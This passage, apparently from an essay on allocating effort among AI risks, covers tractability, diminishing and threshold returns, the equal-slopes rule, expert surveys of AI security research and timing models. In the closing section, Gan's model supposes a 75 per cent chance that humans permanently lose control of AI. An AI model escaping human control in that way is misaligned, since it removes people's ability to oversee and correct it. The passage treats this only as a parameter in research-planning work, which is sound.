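Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 post, which the EA Forum's *Tractability* page recommends, that most problems differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100. He assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of work adds the same chance of a solution, and puts that chance at 10 per cent for a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would add 1 per cent, so ten doublings, or about a thousand times the work, would bring only a 10 per cent chance of solving it. Kwa thinks a thousand times the resources would give humanity a better chance than that even of solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open question in mathematics, or building a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be more or less solved by a single doubling, and few problems that are still important are that easy.

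Sizes can vary by more than this. Kwa imagines someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times as large as another, but suggests that it may also be 100 times less tractable. He thinks the claim about tractability is much stronger than it sounds. He allows for exceptions where the laws of physics may rule out a solution, or where nobody may have a plan for reaching one, as with teleportation. The returns may also be far from logarithmic. For instance, hauling away rubbish takes about the same effort per sackful from start to finish.

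One of Kwa's readers objected that work without progress is evidence that more work may not help. A school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and tried every method they know can reasonably put their chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1 per cent. Another reader argued that when a problem is extremely neglected, there is often an obstacle to working on it. This reader had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could not find any organisation to fund.

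A third objection is that a problem's tractability depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Suppose researchers will solve alignment after twenty years. "Solving alignment" and "solving whichever part of alignment they will solve tomorrow" have the same slope and the same current work, because the same people are doing the same work today in both cases. But the sizes are vastly different, so the tractabilities must be too. Kwa's range therefore applies only to problems of broadly similar scope.

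That restriction matters less for someone comparing whole fields of research, but a hundredfold range is still wide. It supports choosing by size if one of two equally crowded problems is 10,000 times larger than the other, but not if they are as close in size as the risks in the MIT expert survey.

### S-shaped chances of success

Logarithmic returns make the earliest work on a problem the most valuable. Other efforts achieve little until success comes within reach. One way to model this is to suppose that each unit of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The probability of success P then follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic, whose slope is

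dP/dx = k × P × (1 − P)

where k is the natural logarithm of that factor. P × (1 − P) is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1 per cent. Two people who agree about everything except whether a project's chances are 50 per cent or 1 per cent will therefore disagree by a factor of 25 about the value of a little more work on it. The formula is symmetrical, so work on a project that is 99 per cent certain to succeed is worth as little as work on a 1 per cent chance.

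A project that looks hopeless may be a poor choice for one more researcher but a good choice for a very large programme. Suppose one unit of work multiplies the odds of success by 2.72, so that k is 1. One unit would raise a project's chance of success from 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but would raise a second project's chance from 1 per cent to only 2.7 per cent. If a funder could pay for 4.6 units on either project, the first project's chance would rise from 50 per cent to 99 per cent, or the second's from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, a gain of 49 percentage points in each case.

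The formula also leaves out neglectedness, because it assumes that a unit of work has the same effect on the odds however many people already work on the problem. A more realistic assumption may be that equal *percentage* increases in work multiply the odds by the same factor. The slope is then k × P × (1 − P) ÷ x, where x is the amount of work already being done. With equal stakes and the same k, a project with a 1 per cent chance and 50 workers scores 0.0002, and one with a 50 per cent chance and 5,000 workers scores 0.00005. The first project now scores about four times as high because it has so few workers.

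### Measuring slope by experiment

Programmers can sometimes measure the gain from improving one part of a program instead of modelling it. *COZ* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) describes a causal profiler that estimates how much faster the whole program would run if a particular line of code ran faster.

Their first example is a program that runs two functions side by side, one taking about 6.7 seconds and the other about 6.4. A conventional profiler attributes roughly half of the run time to each. But the program finishes only when the slower function does, so eliminating the 6.7-second function would save 0.3 seconds, or 4.5 per cent, and eliminating the other would save nothing.

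Coz cannot make a line of code faster, so it slows down everything else. Whenever the chosen line runs, Coz briefly pauses all the other threads, which are the parts of the program running at the same time. If each pause lasts 40 per cent as long as the line takes, the line has become 40 per cent faster relative to the rest. Coz subtracts the total pause time from the run time and records how quickly the program completed its units of work, such as database transactions. It repeats the experiment with randomly chosen lines and speed-ups, plots the gain for the whole program against the speed-up of each line, and ranks the lines by slope.

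Curtsinger and Berger tried Coz on SQLite, a database built into many phones and web browsers. Coz identified three very simple functions, which together took 0.15 per cent of the run time according to a conventional profiler. They replaced seven lines of code so that SQLite called these functions directly, and their test of inserting rows took 25.6 per cent less time.

According to Amdahl's law, the saving should have been at most 0.15 per cent, but the law assumes that speeding up one part of a program doesn't change how long the other parts take. In this test the program was spending more than 85 per cent of its time in a routine that waits for access to shared resources, and the change presumably shortened the wait. Similarly, the size of an AI risk limits the gain from working on it only if the work doesn't affect the other risks.

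Slopes can also be negative. In Memcached, a system that holds data in memory for quick access, Coz found lines that would slow the program down if they ran faster, because the threads would compete more for the same locks. When Curtsinger and Berger removed an unnecessary lock, Memcached took 9.4 per cent less time. Coz's predictions were accurate in the two cases where they could check them. In one, an image-search program, Coz predicted a 21.4 per cent improvement and they observed 21.2 per cent.

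Coz estimates the gain from making a line 10 per cent faster, but not how many hours that would take, which a programmer also needs to know. Curtsinger and Berger leave the user to judge which lines can be improved.

Reliability engineers, who calculate how likely machines and power plants are to fail, measure size and slope separately. The *Birnbaum measure* of a component is the slope, the change in the system's probability of failure per unit of change in the component's. The *Fussell-Vesely measure* expresses size as a share, the probability that a combination of faults including that component has occurred, given that the system has failed.

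Imagine a cooling system that fails if its valve fails or if both of its pumps fail. The valve has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, each pump has a 10 per cent chance, and the failures are independent. The system then has a 1.1 per cent chance of failing.

| Component | Chance of failing | Birnbaum measure | Fussell-Vesely measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.1% | 0.99 | 9% |
| Each pump | 10% | 0.10 | 91% |

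The pumps have the larger share because they are involved in most failures. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because both pumps are involved in the same failures.) The valve has ten times the derivative because nothing backs it up, so taking a twentieth of a percentage point off its chance of failing would help ten times as much as taking the same amount off a pump's.

If halving one pump's chance of failing takes as much work as halving the valve's, the engineers would do better to start with the pump, because that would lower the system's chance of failing by 0.5 points rather than 0.05. To compare improvements, they have to multiply each component's Birnbaum measure by how much a unit of work would lower that component's chance of failing. Coz also leaves out this second factor.

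### A survey of 105 research areas

Nobody can hold everything else constant to find out which research on AI matters. The nearest substitute so far is to ask researchers what more money would achieve. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on the reliability and security of AI, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each participant chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated areas within them.

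The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

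The importance rating is based on what a complete solution would achieve, so it is closer to an upper limit on the gain from more work than to the size of the problem. The tractability rating is based on a fixed sum of money, not a percentage increase, so it should already reflect how crowded the area is. Multiplying the two ratings is therefore an attempt to estimate the gain from more work, and the result doesn't need to be multiplied by neglectedness.

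| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.68 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

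The promise scores in the last two rows are calculated from the published averages. The experts rated access control as more important than either weapons testing or the monitoring of agents, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues count eight areas as important but not tractable at that scale, although their table of the widest gaps contains nine. Most are in security engineering, and the others concern a deeper understanding of how models work. They suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years. If so, the returns are S-shaped, and a low rating at $10 million is weak evidence of what $200 million would achieve.

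The samples are tiny. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them, and only three people rated the importance of the top area, which got a perfect score. If one of the three had answered 3 instead of 5, that area would have come sixth. The experts may also have favoured their own subjects, but the survey was anonymous, so this can't be checked. All but one of the 53 experts rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism about the opportunities in the field, but people who mostly rate their own work would probably give similar answers.

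Multiplying the ratings is also a problem because the survey doesn't measure how much each step on a scale is worth. Suppose one area scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, while another scores 4 for both. Multiplication puts the second ahead, by 16 to 15. But if each step in importance meant ten times the benefit, and each step in tractability meant twice the progress, the first area would be five times as good. The survey can't settle this, because "strongly agree" expresses confidence that an effect is significant without saying how large it is. For the same reason, although the top area's score of 21.25 is 25 per cent higher than the fifteenth's 17, money could do the same amount of good in both areas or 100 times as much in the top one.

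A scale that starts at 1 also cannot record that more work would do harm. One respondent worried that progress in the top-ranked area would help developers build more dangerous systems, which could cancel out the benefit for safety. In that case the slope could be close to zero, or negative, as it was for some of the code in Memcached.

### Importance and cost-effectiveness in AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also tried to estimate effort in *AI Security Priorities*. They come from several organisations, including the research institute RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated possible projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other people rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the substantial efforts already under way. The final list had 68 projects.

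Gekker and colleagues converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

The 1 stands for the new project. They have no information about how good each effort is, so they divide the value equally, and a third effort gets a third of it. This implies roughly logarithmic returns, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows like a logarithm. But an equal share of the credit can differ greatly from what a newcomer adds. If the existing groups would have succeeded anyway, another group adds almost nothing except perhaps some speed.

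| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for simulated attacks by experts | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Online hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

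By these scores, only the auditing project is in the top ten on both measures. The resource hub is the most cost-effective, but the experts rated it about a fifth as important as the national strategy. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective projects as foundations that the field still lacks, and notes that many of the most important projects are among the hardest to carry out.

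Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is effort multiplied by the number of competing efforts. The denominator is about 4 for the hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing, a difference of several hundred times, while importance differs by a factor of five. Gekker and colleagues report that the number of existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs, so the cost-effectiveness ranking depends mainly on the seven people's ratings of effort.

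Converting a rating of 5 to 100 is a reasonable way to allow for benefits that differ by orders of magnitude, which the 2025 survey did not attempt. But it also means that a few top ratings decide the order. If one of the 14 raters changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average importance would rise by at least 6.4 points, enough to move research on secure code from fifth place, with 41.0 points, to first.

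Irregular also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells audits and simulated attacks, the subjects of the second and third most cost-effective projects, and its staff helped design the method. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. The disclosure and review make the ranking more credible, but those two projects' scores still deserve more caution than the others.

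The scores are for whole projects, so we can infer little from them about how long a high return would last. Once a good resource hub exists, further work on it is worth much less, and the hub scored low on importance, so the total benefit it could bring is limited.

Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it is running, is one of the few projects that both studies assessed, and both panels considered it important and difficult. Their agreement is more persuasive than the exact rank in either list, although the two groups were not entirely separate, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-wrote the agenda and gave feedback on the survey. If the panels are right, a funder who can support a large programme on confidential computing has good reason to consider it. A researcher with one year to give would need to know whether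 such a programme already exists, because a year of isolated work would probably achieve very little.

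## Dividing effort among the risks

Someone with a single researcher-year to give can put it into the risk where an extra year of work would help most. A funder with hundreds of researcher-years has to decide how much work to put into each risk, because the gain from each additional year falls as the work proceeds, and another risk may become the better choice partway through.

### The equal-slopes rule

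Suppose the funder has X units of work and wants to leave as little total risk as possible. The problem is to choose amounts x1, x2, x3 and so on, none of them negative, that minimise

R1(x1) + R2(x2) + R3(x3) + ... subject to x1 + x2 + x3 + ... = X

Assume that every risk has diminishing returns. Take any plan that puts work into two risks, and suppose that the slope at the end of the plan is 0.3 for one and 0.2 for the other. Moving a small amount of work, d, to the steeper risk takes 0.3d points off that risk and adds 0.2d points to the other, so the total falls by 0.1d. As more work moves, the higher slope falls and the lower one rises, and the funder can keep improving the plan until the two are equal. Some risks may have such a low slope that even their first unit of work would achieve less than this common value, and the funder should leave them alone. In the best plan, therefore,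 there is a number λ such that

slope of a risk = λ, if the risk receives work

slope of a risk ≤ λ, if it receives none

With diminishing returns, any plan that meets these conditions is the best one. λ is also how much the total would fall if the funder had one more unit to spend. Economists call this a shadow price.

*Strategy for Cost-Effective Reduction of the Sum of Health Risk Estimates* (Gaylor and Chen, 1997) derives the rule for mixtures of toxic substances. In its invented example, three substances carry risks of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, and halving these risks costs $1 million, $9 million and $3 million respectively. The best way to spend $10 million is to put $2.27 million into reducing the smallest risk, $0.90 million into the middle one and $6.82 million into the largest. This lowers the total risk from 6 in 10,000 to 2.69 in 10,000. The middle risk is twice as large as the smallest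 but gets less than half as much money, because halving it costs nine times as much.

Regulators often try to reduce the risk from every substance to the same level, such as one in a million. Gaylor and Chen point out that this is the best plan only if all the risks cost the same to reduce.

They also consider a regulator who wants to lower a cautious upper limit on the total risk, rather than the best estimate of it. If the errors in the separate estimates are independent, the combined limit is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared limits. A small reduction in a limit of 20 then lowers the combined limit about ten times as much as the same reduction in a limit of 2. A cautious funder should therefore put more work into the largest uncertain risks than a funder who uses best estimates.

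### Three risks and thirty units

Here are three new invented risks from AI. After x units of work on a risk, the remaining risk is r × e^(−kx), where r is its initial size and k is roughly the fraction of the remaining risk that a small unit of work removes. The slope is k times the remaining risk. Enough work would eventually remove each risk almost entirely, so its ceiling equals its size.

| Risk | Size, r (points) | k | Opening slope | Points removed by 30 units on this risk alone |
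|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

To find the best split, write a, b and c for the work on the three risks and set the slopes equal:

0.2 × e^(−0.01a) = 0.5 × e^(−0.1b) = 1.0 × e^(−2c) = λ

Taking logarithms gives a = 100 ln(0.2/λ), b = 10 ln(0.5/λ) and c = 0.5 ln(1/λ). These amounts add up to a budget of 30 units when λ is 0.167. The same steps give the best split for other budgets, except that a risk gets nothing if its opening slope is below λ.

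| Budget | Work on A | Work on B | Work on C | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | under 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 18.1 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 15.7 |

The first third of a unit of work all goes to C, bringing its slope down to 0.5. B and C then share the work until the budget reaches about 10 units, when both their slopes have fallen to 0.2, the same as A's. About nine tenths of any further work goes to A.

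A researcher who has one unit of work and cannot divide it should choose B, because the unit would reduce B by 0.48 points, C by 0.43 and A by 0.20. C's slope starts at twice B's but drops from 1.0 to 0.14 during the unit. With only a tenth of a unit, the researcher should choose C, which would fall by 0.09 points, compared with 0.05 for B. The steepest slope is a reliable guide only when the amount of work is too small to change that slope much.

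A gets most of a large budget although its opening slope is the lowest of the three. On these curves, the size of a risk is its opening slope multiplied by 1/k, where 1/k is the amount of work it takes to bring the slope down to about 37 per cent of its opening value. 1/k is 100 units for A, 10 for B and half a unit for C. So size matters to a funder, because a large risk's slope can last longer. Gaylor and Chen's example also shows this, although they don't remark on it. Their smallest and largest risks have equal opening slopes, but the largest gets three times as much money because its slope lasts three times as long.

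Dividing the 30 units in proportion to the size of each risk would remove 6.8 points, which is nearly as good as the best split and better than the 5.6 points from an equal split. The proportional split does well here only because returns happen to diminish more slowly for the larger risks. If A were a hundred times harder to reduce, with a k of 0.0001, the proportional split would remove 2.6 points, while putting all 30 units into B and C would remove 5.2.

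People who audit an agency's priorities sometimes compare each problem's share of the budget with its share of the risk. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes such a comparison at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which showed that the agency's resources did not go mainly to the risks its staff considered largest. A mismatch may justify a closer look, but it does not prove a mistake. In the best split of 30 units, for example, B gets 37 per cent of the work although it accounts for 20 per cent of the risk.

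Averages can also mislead a funder. Analysts of risk protection typically judge a strategy by indicators such as its ratio of benefit to cost (Špačková and Straub, 2015, *Cost-benefit analysis for optimization of risk protection under budget constraints*). In the best split, the work on C has removed an average of 0.47 points per unit, the work on B 0.30 and the work on A 0.18. These averages might lead an evaluator to recommend moving work from A to C, which would slightly reduce the total removed, because the next unit of work would achieve the same on all three.

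Gaylor and Chen warn that the answer is no more accurate than the assumptions about cost. That is true, but moderate errors in those assumptions do little damage. Suppose the funder believes that A's k is 0.02 when it is really 0.01. The resulting plan puts 22.6 units into A instead of 18.1, and removes 6.9 points instead of 7.1. If the funder believes that k is 0.005, the plan removes 6.8 points. The slopes are almost equal near the best split, so moving a few units from one risk to another changes very little. Errors by a factor of a hundred can do much more damage.

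### Risks that multiply

The rule above minimises a sum. If the risks are independent and any one of them would be fatal, the funder should instead maximise the product of the chances of surviving each. The equal-slopes rule still holds if each slope is divided by the chance of surviving that risk. If A, B and C are independent, the best split of 30 units becomes about 19.7, 9.5 and 0.8, so minimising the sum would misplace only about a unit and a half.

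The difference can be large when survival is unlikely. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent is better than raising the second to 80 per cent, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6 per cent (9 per cent of 40 per cent) rather than 3.2 per cent (4 per cent of 80 per cent).

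Elga and his colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. Each dollar spent on a disaster raised the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount. The best plan then depends on each disaster's ratio of the chance of survival to the gain per dollar. The money should go to the disaster with the lowest ratio until that ratio equals the next lowest, then to both, and so on.

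The 2,072 participants whose answers counted spread the money more evenly than this and gave too little to the disasters that people were least likely to survive. Some participants were told the factor by which spending the whole budget on a disaster would multiply the chance of surviving it, but this did not improve their choices. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. They tested members of the public, not professional funders, and they acknowledge that a fixed gain per dollar is unrealistic.

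In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the adjustment is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90 per cent.

### A risk with a threshold

Diminishing returns are a more serious assumption. Suppose work on A achieves nothing until it totals 25 units, then A falls by 10 points, and more work has no further effect. A security programme might be like this if attackers can get in through any gap it leaves.

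A's slope is now zero at the start, so a funder who always follows the steepest slope will never work on it. The funder divides all 30 units between B and C, with about 28.2 going to B and 1.8 to C, and this removes 5.2 points. Putting 25 units into A and dividing the other 5 between B and C would remove 12.1 points.

Checking the slopes would not reveal the mistake, because the worse plan also satisfies the rule, with equal slopes for B and C and a lower one for A. When returns are not diminishing, a plan can satisfy the rule without being the best, so the funder has to work out at least one plan that takes A past its threshold and one that leaves A out, and compare the totals. Ten such risks give 1,024 combinations, although a limited budget will exclude many of them.

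The best plan can also change abruptly with the budget. With 24 units, the funder should spend nothing on A, but with 25 it should spend everything on A, which would then yield 10 points, twice as many as B and C together. Half-funding A is the worst choice with either budget.

A single researcher with one unit faces a different decision. Spent on A, the unit removes 10 points if it completes the 25 units required, and nothing otherwise. Spent on B, it removes 0.48 points. The researcher should therefore join A only if the chance that the programme would fall short without that unit and succeed with it is more than 4.8 per cent.

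Uncertainty about the threshold makes the difference between funder and researcher smaller. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 50 units, each unit on A removes an expected 0.2 points, just as A's first unit did in the original example. The equal-slopes rule then applies again, this time to expected values. The best plan puts about 20 of the 30 units into A and removes an expected 7.4 points. A funder who knows that the threshold is at 25 can remove 12.1 points, so finding out where a threshold lies can be worth a good deal of work.

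### Ranking by score

Few organisations estimate curves like these. Many instead score each risk with a simple formula, such as probability multiplied by impact, and deal with the highest-scoring risks first until the money runs out. The severity score in the MIT expert survey gives a ranking of this kind, although Saeri and colleagues did not propose using it to divide a budget. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) used computer simulations to test how much risk such formulas remove. In some cases they removed as little as 60 per cent of the risk that the best use of the same money would have removed.

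An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved between 98 and 100 per cent of the maximum reduction, except with the smallest budgets, which could pay for work on very few risks. The exception presumably arises because the funder has to buy whole projects. Suppose the budget is 10 units, one project costs 6 units and removes 6.6 points of risk, and two others each cost 5 units and remove 5 points. The first project has the highest ratio, but buying it leaves too little money for either of the others, which would together remove 10 points. With a budget of several hundred units, the few left over would hardly matter.

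Cox assumed that the components of each risk were independent and that no project affected another. He considers these conditions favourable to the simple formulas, which could therefore do worse in practice. But the risk reductions and costs in his simulations were known, whereas anyone using the better index on AI risks would have to estimate both.

Ranking projects by their ratio of benefit to cost can mislead when projects succeed or fail together, even if every ratio is accurate. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) discusses this problem. Suppose a funder can afford two of three equally expensive methods of preventing the same disaster. Two of the methods each have a 50 per cent chance of working, but they rest on the same theory, so either both work or neither does. The third has an independent 40 per cent chance. Funding the two highest-scoring methods gives a 50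 per cent chance of preventing the disaster, while funding one of them and the third method gives a 70 per cent chance.

### The lives lost to misallocated spending

The best-known estimate of the losses from poor allocation comes from American health and safety policy. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) gives figures for 587 measures. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

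Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then examined the 185 measures that had national figures. Tengs describes the work in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them would have saved about 1,230,000 years. The difference is roughly 60,000 lives a year.

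Their best plan follows the equal-slopes rule, adapted to measures with a fixed cost per year of life saved. It includes every measure that saves a year of life for less than about $600,000 and none that costs more. The same money could have saved twice as many years as it did under the existing pattern, but the average cost under that pattern doesn't show this, and at only about $36,000 per year of life it looks like good value.

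Tengs also took ten of the measures, which together cost $210 million a year, and calculated what the same sum would achieve if officials funded them in different orders.

| Order of funding | Years of life saved per year |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Most years saved by the full programme first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest programme first | 8,367 |
| Most people affected first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

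Ranking by the number of people affected is close to ranking by size, and ranking by the years that a full programme would save is close to ranking by ceiling. Neither does badly here. Funding by ceiling saves 968 fewer years of life than funding by cost-effectiveness, and almost all of the difference comes from screening black newborns for sickle cell disease. Full screening saves 961 years for about $227,000, roughly a thousandth of the budget. Like C in the invented example, it is small but very steep, and a funder who began with the biggest programmes would run out of money before reaching it.

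The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, challenges the estimate of 60,000 lives because many of the measures never took effect, so there was no spending on them to move to medical care. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the EPA had put only eleven of those into effect. The list included 31 bans on asbestos products, but the EPA never issued ten of them and a court overturned the other 21.

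Tengs replied that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 measures, and that the experts she consulted said measures the EPA had never ordered might still be partly in place. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. She also found duplicates, such as two entries for arsenic from glass plants, at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. If the calculation treated these as separate measures, some of the apparent savings could have come just from using one analyst's figure instead of another's.

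She also objects to what the study counted as a benefit. It left out non-fatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems. It also discounted future years of life by 5 per cent a year, so that a year lived 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. Both choices make controls on cancer-causing pollution look worse, since cancer often appears decades after exposure.

These criticisms make the figure of 60,000 unreliable, though Heinzerling acknowledges that the published information is not enough to tell how far off it is. They cast less doubt on the finding that measures differ enormously in what they achieve per dollar. The study also compared actual spending with an ideal division that no official had the authority to carry out, because the money belonged to hospitals, drivers, manufacturers and many public agencies. Anyone who calculates the best division of effort across all AI risks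 will face a similar problem, since no one directs the whole field.

### Knowing that a risk deserves more work

A funder can often improve a plan without knowing the best one. In another of Tengs's examples, the United States spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus, at a cost of $5.4 million per year of life saved. Sickle cell screening cost $236 per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to screening would have covered the fifth of black newborns who went unscreened, and saved 192 years of life annually. A funder could recommend this without knowing the right national budget for either programme. The costs per year of life saved differ by a factor of about 23,000, so the conclusion would hold despite very large errors in the estimates, including most of those that Heinzerling describes.

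The same argument applies to AI. A person who doesn't know what share of public money should go to AI safety may still be confident that the present share is too small, if cheap and useful measures remain undone. This requires only comparing two slopes at the current level of work, which is far easier than estimating two whole curves.

With diminishing returns, the best plan gives more work than now to the risk that currently has the steepest slope, and less to the risk with the lowest slope, if it has any to lose. Comparing the slopes does not show how much work to move, or whether the risks in between should gain or lose work. Suppose A, B and C each have 10 units now. The slopes are then 0.181 for A, 0.184 for B and practically zero for C, so C clearly has too much. B's slope is slightly steeper than A's, but the best plan moves about 8 of C's units to A and only 1 to B, because B's slope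 falls much faster as work is added.

Using the initial slopes to allocate all the work can do harm. Before any work begins, B has a steeper slope than A, so the next unit should go to B. But if the funder keeps following that advice until all 30 units are on B, they remove 4.8 points, which is less than the 5.2 from putting everything into A. Someone has to re-estimate the slopes as the work proceeds.

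Showing that more work on a risk would be worthwhile does not show that researchers should move to it from another risk, where additional work might achieve more. Most advocates can show that their own problem deserves more work than it gets, but with a fixed number of researchers, not every problem can get more. Their claim becomes useful once they name which other work should shrink.

The method fails when there is a threshold. If A needs 25 units before the work has any effect, moving each of the first 24 units from B to A looks like a mistake. A funder who tests each small change separately will never start on A, and will miss the 12.1-point plan.

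## Allowing for timing, other people's work and one's own skills

A slope estimated for a whole field describes what an average researcher would add this year if everyone else carried on as before. Few people are in exactly that position, so the slope a particular person should use depends on their skills, what other people do and when the work is done. A virologist and a programmer will not achieve the same on computer security, hundreds of people may follow the same advice at once, and a year of work may be worth more now than in ten years' time.

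### Dangers that may come early

Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives soon, whereas people can keep adding to the work on one that arrives later. Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that scenarios in which AI arrives soon may deserve more work than their probability alone would justify.

He again assumes logarithmic returns, but the gain from another unit of work is now inversely proportional to all the work done by the time a solution is needed, including work that nobody has started yet. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that dangerous AI arrives early, after 100 researcher-years of preparation, and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives late, after 2,000. If the two problems are equally hard, the value of another researcher-year is proportional to 0.1/100 for the early scenario and 0.5/2,000 for the late one. A researcher-year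 spent on the early scenario is therefore worth four times as much, even though that scenario is only a fifth as likely.

Cotton-Barratt's own comparison also allows for how well people can foresee what will be useful:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (early probability ÷ late probability) × (early relevance ÷ late relevance) × (late total work ÷ early total work)

He defined "early" as within 20 years and "late" as the 50 years after that. He collected estimates of each ratio from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable as work on the late one.

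This leaves out an important benefit of working on the late scenario: work done now can attract more people and money over the following decades. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the work on each scenario grows exponentially because work attracts more work. Someone who raises the total so far by 1 per cent then raises every later total by 1 per cent too. With logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the comparison depends only on the probability of each scenario and how much work it has already received. The median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much. The ratio of the value of early work to that of late work is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable.

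Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and leans slightly towards more work on early scenarios. But the estimates allow a wide range of answers. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. More than half of his 20-year period has passed, so anyone using the formula today needs new probabilities and totals.

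### Safety research during rapid progress

Two models by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cover timing over months instead of decades. In both, an AI company divides its compute (chips and the data centres that house them) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. If nobody intervenes, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The company gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers, and its compute doubles every six months.

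Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system by the same proportion. Returns diminish steeply, so giving safety research 20 times its usual share of compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. The risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks when to do extra safety research and who should give up compute for it. If customers sacrifice 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period, and the company spreads the extra research evenly, safety gets 14.8 per cent of compute throughout and the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent. Doing more of the research early reduces the risk to 51 per cent for the same sacrifice. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than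 a third of compute on safety and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the growth in capability. Early research helps more because the knowledge protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the systems are weaker and there is less compute to give up.

Taking the compute from capability research would give safety researchers more time, but it would also prolong exposure to each dangerous system and delay the benefits of the finished one. The better source depends on how much compute customers can use after the period ends. If they would then get more than 63.5 per cent of the company's compute, finishing early is valuable and the compute for safety should come from customers. If they would get less, some should also come from capability research. But if capability research already takes more than about 64 per cent of compute at the start, cutting it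 is the better choice however much customers could use later.

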